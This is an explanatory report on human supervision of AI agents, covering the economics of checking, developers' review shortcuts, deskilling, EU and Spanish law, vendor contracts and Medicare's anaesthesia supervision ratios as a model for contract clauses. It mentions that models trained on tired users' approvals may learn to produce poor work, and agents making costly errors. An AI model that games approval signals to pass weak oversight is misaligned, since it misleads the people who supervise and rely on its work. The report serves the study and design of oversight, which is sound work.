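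A simple example shows how this could happen. Checking a task takes effort worth $4.50 to a worker, 3% of tasks contain an error, and the worker loses $250 for each error that gets through. Checking is worthwhile only for a worker who catches at least 60% of errors, so a small difference in catch rate, such as 59% instead of 61%, determines whether a worker checks every task or none.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which found that motivating people to oversee AI may become harder and more expensive for firms as the AI becomes more reliable. In one example, a better agent makes errors in only 2% of tasks, and a worker has to catch 90% of them for checking to be worthwhile, so many people who used to check will stop. A worker who catches 60% of the errors would need to lose $375 per missed error to keep checking. If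 the error rate were 0.3%, the loss would have to be $2,500.

### How developers check coding agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least once a week. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was working. They mostly supervised it before it started, by limiting what it could do and agreeing on a plan with it, and after it finished, by reviewing the result.

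Reviewing was difficult because the agents produced so much code and the developers hadn't written it themselves. One spent a long time finding out how to make a change as small as a font size. When an agent corrected a mistake, some developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had also changed something else. To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, on the assumption that the agent had followed it.
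- They treated code as correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the agent's summaries, explanations and code for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know enough to check it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

The first two shortcuts work only if the agent follows its plan and the tests are good. The hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, for example, were all in code that had passed its check. Skimming works best for faults that are easy to see. Some developers compared the answers of two agents, which is more useful if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

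Other developers were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how it worked. Another sometimes reviewed an agent's code "more stringently than if it was a person" who had written it. The same developers could be relaxed about prototypes that nobody would depend on, so how much they checked depended partly on how serious a mistake would be.

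The interviews show which shortcuts experienced users take, but not whether those users were more careful when they started, because the researchers spoke to each developer only once, in July or August 2025. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which needed less supervision. People who now leave agents to run for hours may supervise them differently.

### Do supervisors lose the skills they need?

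Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents can erode the skills that supervision requires. Someone who hands over a task practises it less, pays less attention to its details and gradually becomes worse at noticing errors. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's failure as the machine does more by itself.

The studies behind this argument differ in how directly they apply to agents. Research from long before AI agents found that operators who mostly watch an automated system lose track of what it is doing, and an agent's supervisor is in a similar position. Studies of AI assistants have found less critical thinking and too much trust in fluent answers. Initial evidence also suggests that people who write essays with a language model have weaker brain connectivity during the task. But writing an essay with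 a chatbot is different from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during a task does not prove that someone has lost a skill.

A randomised trial gives clearer evidence about learning. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, 2026), BCG consultants who were given ChatGPT and training in how to use it scored 49, 20 and 18 points higher than a control group on three data-science tasks outside their expertise. On two of the tasks, they performed nearly as well as BCG's data scientists. But afterwards they were no better than the control group at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

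The consultants in this trial neither lost nor gained a skill. They could produce data-science work without becoming better at judging it. A firm that promotes people to supervise agents because they do well with AI could therefore end up with supervisors who cannot spot the agents' mistakes.

Weak supervision could also affect future agents, because developers commonly use human feedback to train AI models. If tired users approve poor work and a developer treats those approvals as a sign of quality, the next model may learn to produce more poor work.

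Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. They also want firms to preserve employees' knowledge of the work itself. Firms could do this by having supervisors complete one case in 20 themselves before seeing the agent's answer. That would keep supervisors in practice, reduce the agent's influence on their answers and give the firm an independent estimate of the agent's error rate. But a supervisor who handles 2,000 cases a month would have to complete 100 of them personally.

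### Are experienced users careless or selective?

If experienced users approve more requests without reading them closely, a more favourable explanation is that they have learned which steps are safe and which need attention, and have moved from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The interviews with developers partly support this. Someone who forbids an agent to delete certain files and agrees a plan with it beforehand has less reason to read every request.

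The share of requests that users approve cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, five of them harmful. A careful user who rejects those five and a careless user who rejects five at random both approve 95, but the careless user on average lets nearly all of the harmful ones through. A rising approval rate could also mean that the agent has improved.

Better evidence would come from following the same users over time and occasionally planting harmful requests or errors in a safe test environment. The two explanations predict different results:

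| What to measure as users gain experience | If they become complacent | If they become selective |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors they catch | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Time they spend on risky requests | Falls along with the time they spend on safe ones | Stays the same while the time they spend on safe ones falls |
| When they interrupt the agent | Mostly after an obvious failure | Before a mistake does much damage |
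| Errors that others find later in similar tasks | Increase, unless the agent has improved | Do not increase |

A study should follow the same people over time, because careless users may stop using agents after a serious mistake. Comparing new and experienced users would then make experience look more helpful than it is. The planted errors should also stay equally difficult, since experienced users may give their agents harder work.

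A test like this needs few planted errors if the detection rate falls sharply. If users caught 60% of planted errors in their first month and 30% after a year, about 42 errors in each period would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A drop from 37% to 30%, the size of the effect in the ALEX-3 experiment, would require about 700 in each period. These numbers assume that each catch or miss is independent of the others, so a test with only a few users would need more errors.

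### Label, habit and billing

An agent's label, its users' habits and how its vendor bills for it could each affect how well people supervise it. Evidence that one of these affects supervision does not necessarily show that the others do.

A randomised experiment provides the most direct evidence that labelling an agent an employee affects supervision, but the effect has not been shown to hold for managers in general. It appeared only in small groups of managers at firms that list agents on their organisation charts. The AI employee also differed from the tool in its history and working relationship, so the label alone may not explain the effect. The next step would be to recruit several hundred managers from such firms and give the tool and the AI employee the same six months of service.

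The claim that habit weakens supervision has broader support. The developers' shortcuts, the economics of checking and decades of research on automation all suggest that people will check a reliable system less. But the studies of agents described here mostly observe people once or for a short time, so they are stronger evidence that supervisors miss errors and take shortcuts than that the same supervisors get worse over time.

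The argument that the billing unit matters is economic. The earlier cost model showed that the billing unit can affect how many agents a firm adds without hiring another supervisor. The ALEX-3 experiment provides no evidence on this, because its descriptions of the tool, ALEX-3 and Alex did not mention a price or a licence. A firm's bill also can't be inferred from its organisation chart, as Microsoft's change to the Agent 365 licence showed.

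Price could still influence supervisors, since a monthly fee that resembles a salary may make software seem more like an employee. Researchers could test this by telling some managers that an agent costs $2,000 a month and others that it costs $0.10 per action. Half of each group would read that the agent is a tool and half that it is an employee, with everything else the same. If the salary-like price reduced checking only when the agent was called a tool, it would probably be acting as a substitute for the employee label. If it reduced checking equally under both labels, the price would be affecting supervision independently of the label.

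## What do law and contracts require of the firm that deploys an agent?

A firm that deploys an AI agent has to answer to whoever suffers from the agent's mistakes. It can't discipline, dismiss or sue the agent as it might an employee, since the agent has no job to lose and no money to pay damages. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees, because its website chatbot had misinformed him about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

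Some managers in the ALEX-3 experiment partly blamed the AI, but that would not reduce their firm's liability. A firm may also have to supervise its agents before anything goes wrong, depending on what the agents do and where they do it.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its rules on human oversight apply to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be able to:

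- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer of a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

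Neither article sets a supervision ratio. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Otherwise, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A regulator could argue that someone who supervises 43 agents and has time to check an eighth of their work lacks the "necessary support", but the firm could argue that its agents pose too little risk to need more checking.

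Many agents fall outside these rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and their safety components, plus systems intended for eight areas of use, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions, which is not high-risk, with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, which is. An agent that handles refunds for a shop would not normally be high-risk, however much money it loses. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 while running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, a use that the high-risk list does not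 cover.

Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for most of the listed uses, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A firm that uses an agent to screen applicants in December 2026 therefore has almost a year before Article 26 applies to it.

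The amendments also weakened a duty that already applies to every deployer, whatever its system's risk. Firms used to have to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development. A firm could probably comply by offering supervisors a course, even if they learned little from it.

The oversight rules may be hard to enforce once they apply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to expensive tests of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a firm has named and trained a supervisor, but only a test can show how many errors that person catches. IAPP warns that firms tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight, which would not satisfy even a good checklist.

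Gardhouse and colleagues make the more basic objection that the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They add that agents widen the gap between what model developers, agent vendors and deployers know about a system. The deployer must provide the supervisors but depends on the vendor to tell them what to look for.

### The right to reach a person

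Some laws protect customers directly by giving them access to a human. The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, lets people ask for human intervention when software alone makes certain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. This narrow right does not help a customer when a customer-service agent keeps misunderstanding a question about a broken kettle.

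Spain has gone much further. Law 10/2025, which the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2025) published last December, forbids firms to offer customer service only through automated systems. Clifford Chance's *Los servicios de atención al cliente* (2026) explains that a customer who asks for a person by phone must reach one within three minutes in at least 95% of cases on average. A customer unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor. According to CAEB, a business federation in the Balearic Islands, the option must be available at any point in the interaction, and a firm may not end a call because the wait is too long.

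The law covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, transport and banking. They have until 28 December 2026 to comply, according to Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*.

The three-minute rule sets a staffing requirement that adjusts to the workload. In the earlier queueing example, 50 agents escalate 5% of their cases, which is enough to occupy five people. If all of these cases were phone calls from customers who want a person, eight staff would answer about 93% of them within three minutes, so the firm would need a ninth, who would raise the figure to 98%. If the escalation rate doubled, the firm would need 15 staff. A firm with a worse agent therefore has to employ more people, and nobody has to decide in advance how many agents each person can handle.

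In the United States, Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced a bill with a similar aim in July 2025, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025), but it has not become law. TCPAWorld's *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025) reports that firms would have to tell customers at the start of a conversation if they are dealing with AI or with someone abroad, and transfer them to a person in the United States on request. Firms would also have to certify their compliance to the Federal Trade Commission every year. The bill is partly a jobs measure, and industry analysts cited in Mitchell's *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (2025) warned that it could create more problems than it solved.

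A few American states also restrict what a firm may call its agent. Oregon bars nonhuman agents from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". California prohibits AI systems from implying that their care or advice comes from a licensed health professional. Both laws took effect in January 2026. They stop vendors from selling an "AI registered nurse" in those states, but they do not cover unlicensed roles such as marketing analyst, where firms have so far placed most of their AI employees.

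### What vendors' contracts leave to the buyer

Standard contracts make it difficult for a firm that has compensated a customer to recover the money from the agent's vendor. OpenAI advertises dots as assistants that can take on continuing responsibilities, but its general terms of use from December 2024 required users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before relying on or sharing it. Salesforce has marketed Agentforce as "digital labor", but its AI policy, first published in 2023, required a human to make the final decision wherever the result would have legal or similarly significant effects. Both vendors left the deploying firm with the duty to check the work they sold. Large firms can negotiate other terms.

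Both companies' terms also limited the vendor's liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, a common clause in software contracts. The billing unit therefore affects how much a buyer could recover. The table applies such a limit to the five agents in the earlier cost model, which together complete 2,000 tasks a month under one supervisor.

| Billing unit | Illustrative price | Most the vendor would owe |
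|---|---|---|
| Per-agent price | $2,000 per agent per month | $120,000 |
| Usage price | $0.10 per action, with ten actions per task | $24,000 |
| Outcome price | $0.99 per task, if every task counts as a result | $23,760 |
| Per-human licence | $15 per month for the supervisor | $180 |

At the model's error and catch rates, and $300 per missed error, the firm loses $86,400 a year. Only the limit under the per-agent price would cover that. The firm would first have to show that the vendor was responsible, which is hard if the contract made the firm responsible for checking.

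A revised EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes it easier to claim directly against software makers. It treats software as a product, so makers can be liable for defects even if they were not negligent. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a firm whose agent sends out wrong refunds cannot use it to recover the money.

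Insurance fills only part of the gap. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, began offering American insurers optional exclusions for generative AI that they can add to a firm's general liability policy. Such policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so they never covered many of an agent's ordinary mistakes. In 2025, Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling specialist policies that pay for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. An insurer pricing such a policy has good reason to ask how the firm supervises its agents, and could charge less if the firm can show its catch rate.

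### How Medicare pays for supervision

American anaesthetists already work under a payment rule that depends on a supervision ratio. An anaesthetist can look after one patient alone or direct the anaesthesia for several operations at once, with a nurse anaesthetist or another qualified person in each room. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays the anaesthetist less per operation for directing several at once.

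An anaesthetist's full fee is a number of units multiplied by a local dollar rate. Each procedure has a fixed number of base units, and every 15 minutes adds a time unit. CMS's *Payment for Moderate Sedation Services* (2017), a manual from the agency that runs Medicare, sets the payment at 50% of the full fee for an anaesthetist who directs two to four operations at once. An anaesthetist who directs more than four gets only three base units for each operation, plus one time unit for being present when the patient goes to sleep.

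Suppose each operation has seven base units and lasts two hours, and a unit is worth $20:

| Operations at once | Fee for each operation | Anaesthetist's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, performed personally | $300 | $300 |
| 2 | $150 | $300 |
| 3 | $150 | $450 |
| 4 | $150 | $600 |
| 5 | $60 to $80 | $300 to $400 |

A fifth simultaneous operation cuts the anaesthetist's total earnings by at least a third. At $60 each, the anaesthetist would need ten operations at once to earn as much as with four. The rule does not forbid a fifth operation, but it removes the financial reason for one.

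To earn the 50% rate, the anaesthetist must stay within the ratio and also examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anaesthesia plan, take part in its most demanding stages, make sure a qualified person does the rest, check on the patient frequently, stay available for emergencies and provide care afterwards. The medical record has to show the main steps. CMS counts every overlapping operation towards the limit, including those on patients with other insurance.

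The 50% rate dates from 1998, and Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, still used the same threshold in July 2026. According to AAPC, an association for medical billing staff, a fifth operation that overlaps by even a minute can move an anaesthetist into the lower category.

The rule's weakness is that it rewards anaesthetists for working up to the limit, because each additional operation between two and four brings in another $150.

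### Do patients do worse when anaesthetists are spread thinly?

The best evidence on this comes from Burns and colleagues' *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022). The researchers used records of major operations at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They used anaesthetists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations each patient's anaesthetist was covering on average. They then matched patients on health, type of operation and hospital, which left 578,815 patients for analysis. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of serious complication.

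| Average number of overlapping operations | Patients | Died or had a serious complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The remaining 48,555 patients had an anaesthetist to themselves. About one more patient in every 145 was harmed in the last row of the table than in the first. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the plausible range for the increase in the odds is 9% to 21%. If staffing caused the whole difference, it harmed about 460 of the 67,010 patients in the last group.

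That is far from certain, because nobody assigned the patients at random. Matching can account only for differences that hospitals record, and a hospital that gives its anaesthetists heavy workloads may also cut back on other care. The study could also understate the risk if hospitals give anaesthetists with heavy workloads the patients who look safest. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledged in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that others need to replicate the result.

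The study also went no higher than four operations, so it cannot show whether Medicare set the right limit. The increase in harm within the permitted range suggests that the limit is too high for at least some patients. Dexter, Epstein and Titler are more cautious about safety in their review, *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed*. They conclude that extra anaesthesia staff may reduce the risk to patients but definitely reduce the time operating rooms spend idle, and that there are many more chances to save time than to prevent harm.

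None of these numbers can be copied into a contract for AI agents, because each operation has a trained person in the room who can see trouble and call for help, and most agents have nobody in that position. The design is still useful. Medicare pays for supervision separately, lists what the supervisor must do and stops rewarding anyone who supervises too much at once.

### Writing supervision into a contract

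A firm could buy agents on terms that do the same. The cost model shows roughly how five possible clauses would work. In it, a supervisor costs $9,000 a month, can review 2,000 tasks and catches 60% of the errors.

A clause that **names a supervisor for each seat** is very easy to write and helps show who has oversight under Article 26. On its own, it has the same problem as Microsoft's sponsors, who can be responsible for an agent without ever reading its work. The clause would be more useful if it also reserved time for supervision. Supervising each agent's 400 tasks takes about 32 hours, a fifth of a supervisor's month.

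With a cap of five agents per supervisor, the supervisor can review everything the agents do. But if a new model lets each agent do twice as much, half of the work goes unreviewed even though the firm is still within the cap. A firm could also merge five agents into one and count it as a single agent. A cap of 2,000 tasks per supervisor avoids both problems.

A buyer that hires an outside company to supervise its agents could copy Medicare more closely. The buyer might pay $1,800 per agent when a supervisor has five or fewer agents, and $300 per agent when a supervisor has more. The company would receive $9,000 for a supervisor with five agents and $6,000 for one with 20, so it would be paid less for giving a supervisor 20 agents instead of five.

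The firm can pay a reviewer to check a random sample of finished tasks. If about 3% of tasks are wrong, 280 reviews a month are enough to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. At $4.50 each, they cost $1,260 a month. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would report a rate of 1.8% instead of 3%, so the firm should plant some known errors to find out how many the reviewer misses. The reviewer should not work for the vendor, and the fee should be the same whether or not the sample contains errors.

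**Staffed hours for escalations.** The contract can set a maximum wait, as Spanish law does, instead of a number of staff. This is the easiest of the five to check, because phone and chat systems record waiting times. But it does not require anyone to look for mistakes that nobody escalates.

Making the vendor liable for missed errors gives it a strong reason to improve the agent, but it can make the buyer careless. At $300 per missed error, the supervisor in the cost model is worth hiring. But if the vendor agrees to refund half of every loss, the supervisor saves the buyer only $5,400 a month, less than the $9,000 salary, so the buyer saves money by ending the reviews. The combined cost of errors and supervision then rises from $16,200 to $18,000 a month.

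One solution is to make the vendor pay for losses only if the buyer has carried out the agreed reviews. The buyer would then keep the supervisor, because its monthly cost is $12,600 with one and $18,000 without. Another solution is to make the vendor bear the whole loss and do the reviewing itself, which would be worthwhile because reviewing costs less than the losses it prevents. This works only if the vendor's staff know enough about the buyer's business to recognise a mistake.

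Any liability clause also depends on sampling or customer complaints to reveal missed errors, and it divides losses only between the vendor and the buyer. Customers still bear the harm that the firm in the cost model left to them unless they claim, and few people will go to a tribunal over $150, though Moffatt did over a somewhat larger sum.

### Is a fixed ratio too crude?

A cap is open to Gartner's objection that a simple count ignores how much attention each agent needs, and research on anaesthesia supports that objection. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, argue that the number of operations one anaesthetist can direct depends on how often several reach a critical stage together and on whether a colleague can step in. Demand for supervision peaks early in the morning, when many operations start at once and each needs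 the anaesthetist for about 22 minutes. They found that going from two operations per anaesthetist to three greatly increased how often nobody was free to supervise a critical stage, mostly before 8 a.m.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists disputed the study in a letter, *Flawed Model Misrepresents the Impact of Anesthesiologists to Patient Safety* (2012), endorsed by all the officers of its administrative council. Epstein and Dexter measured moments when no supervisor was free, not harm to patients. Their point about timing holds whether or not those moments led to harm, and it follows from the same arithmetic as the queue for escalations.

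The data on nurses are harder to interpret. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* compared English hospital trusts, 31 of which had data on individual wards. On medical wards, trusts with six patients or fewer per nurse had 11% lower mortality than those with ten or more. The estimate for surgical wards was also 11%, but it was less precise and not statistically significant, probably because far fewer surgical patients die. On medical wards, trusts with seven patients per nurse did little better than those with nine, so a limit of eight might have achieved almost nothing.

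A defender of fixed ratios can accept all this and still argue that an outsider can check a count of agents or tasks from ordinary records, while "adequate supervision" is a matter of opinion until something goes wrong. In practice, the alternative to a crude limit is often no limit, as in Microsoft's licence for Agent 365. A contract can also set different limits for different work, such as 2,000 routine tasks per supervisor but only 200 that involve payments above $500.

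The stronger worry is that firms will treat a limit as a target, as an anaesthetist can when each operation up to the fourth brings more pay. A firm could guard against this by automatically lowering the limit whenever the sampled error rate or the wait for escalations exceeds an agreed level. It can also reduce the load without hiring anyone by spreading out the work. Epstein and Dexter suggest staggering the first operations of the day, and a firm whose agents all send their invoices for approval at nine on the first of the month could stagger those too.
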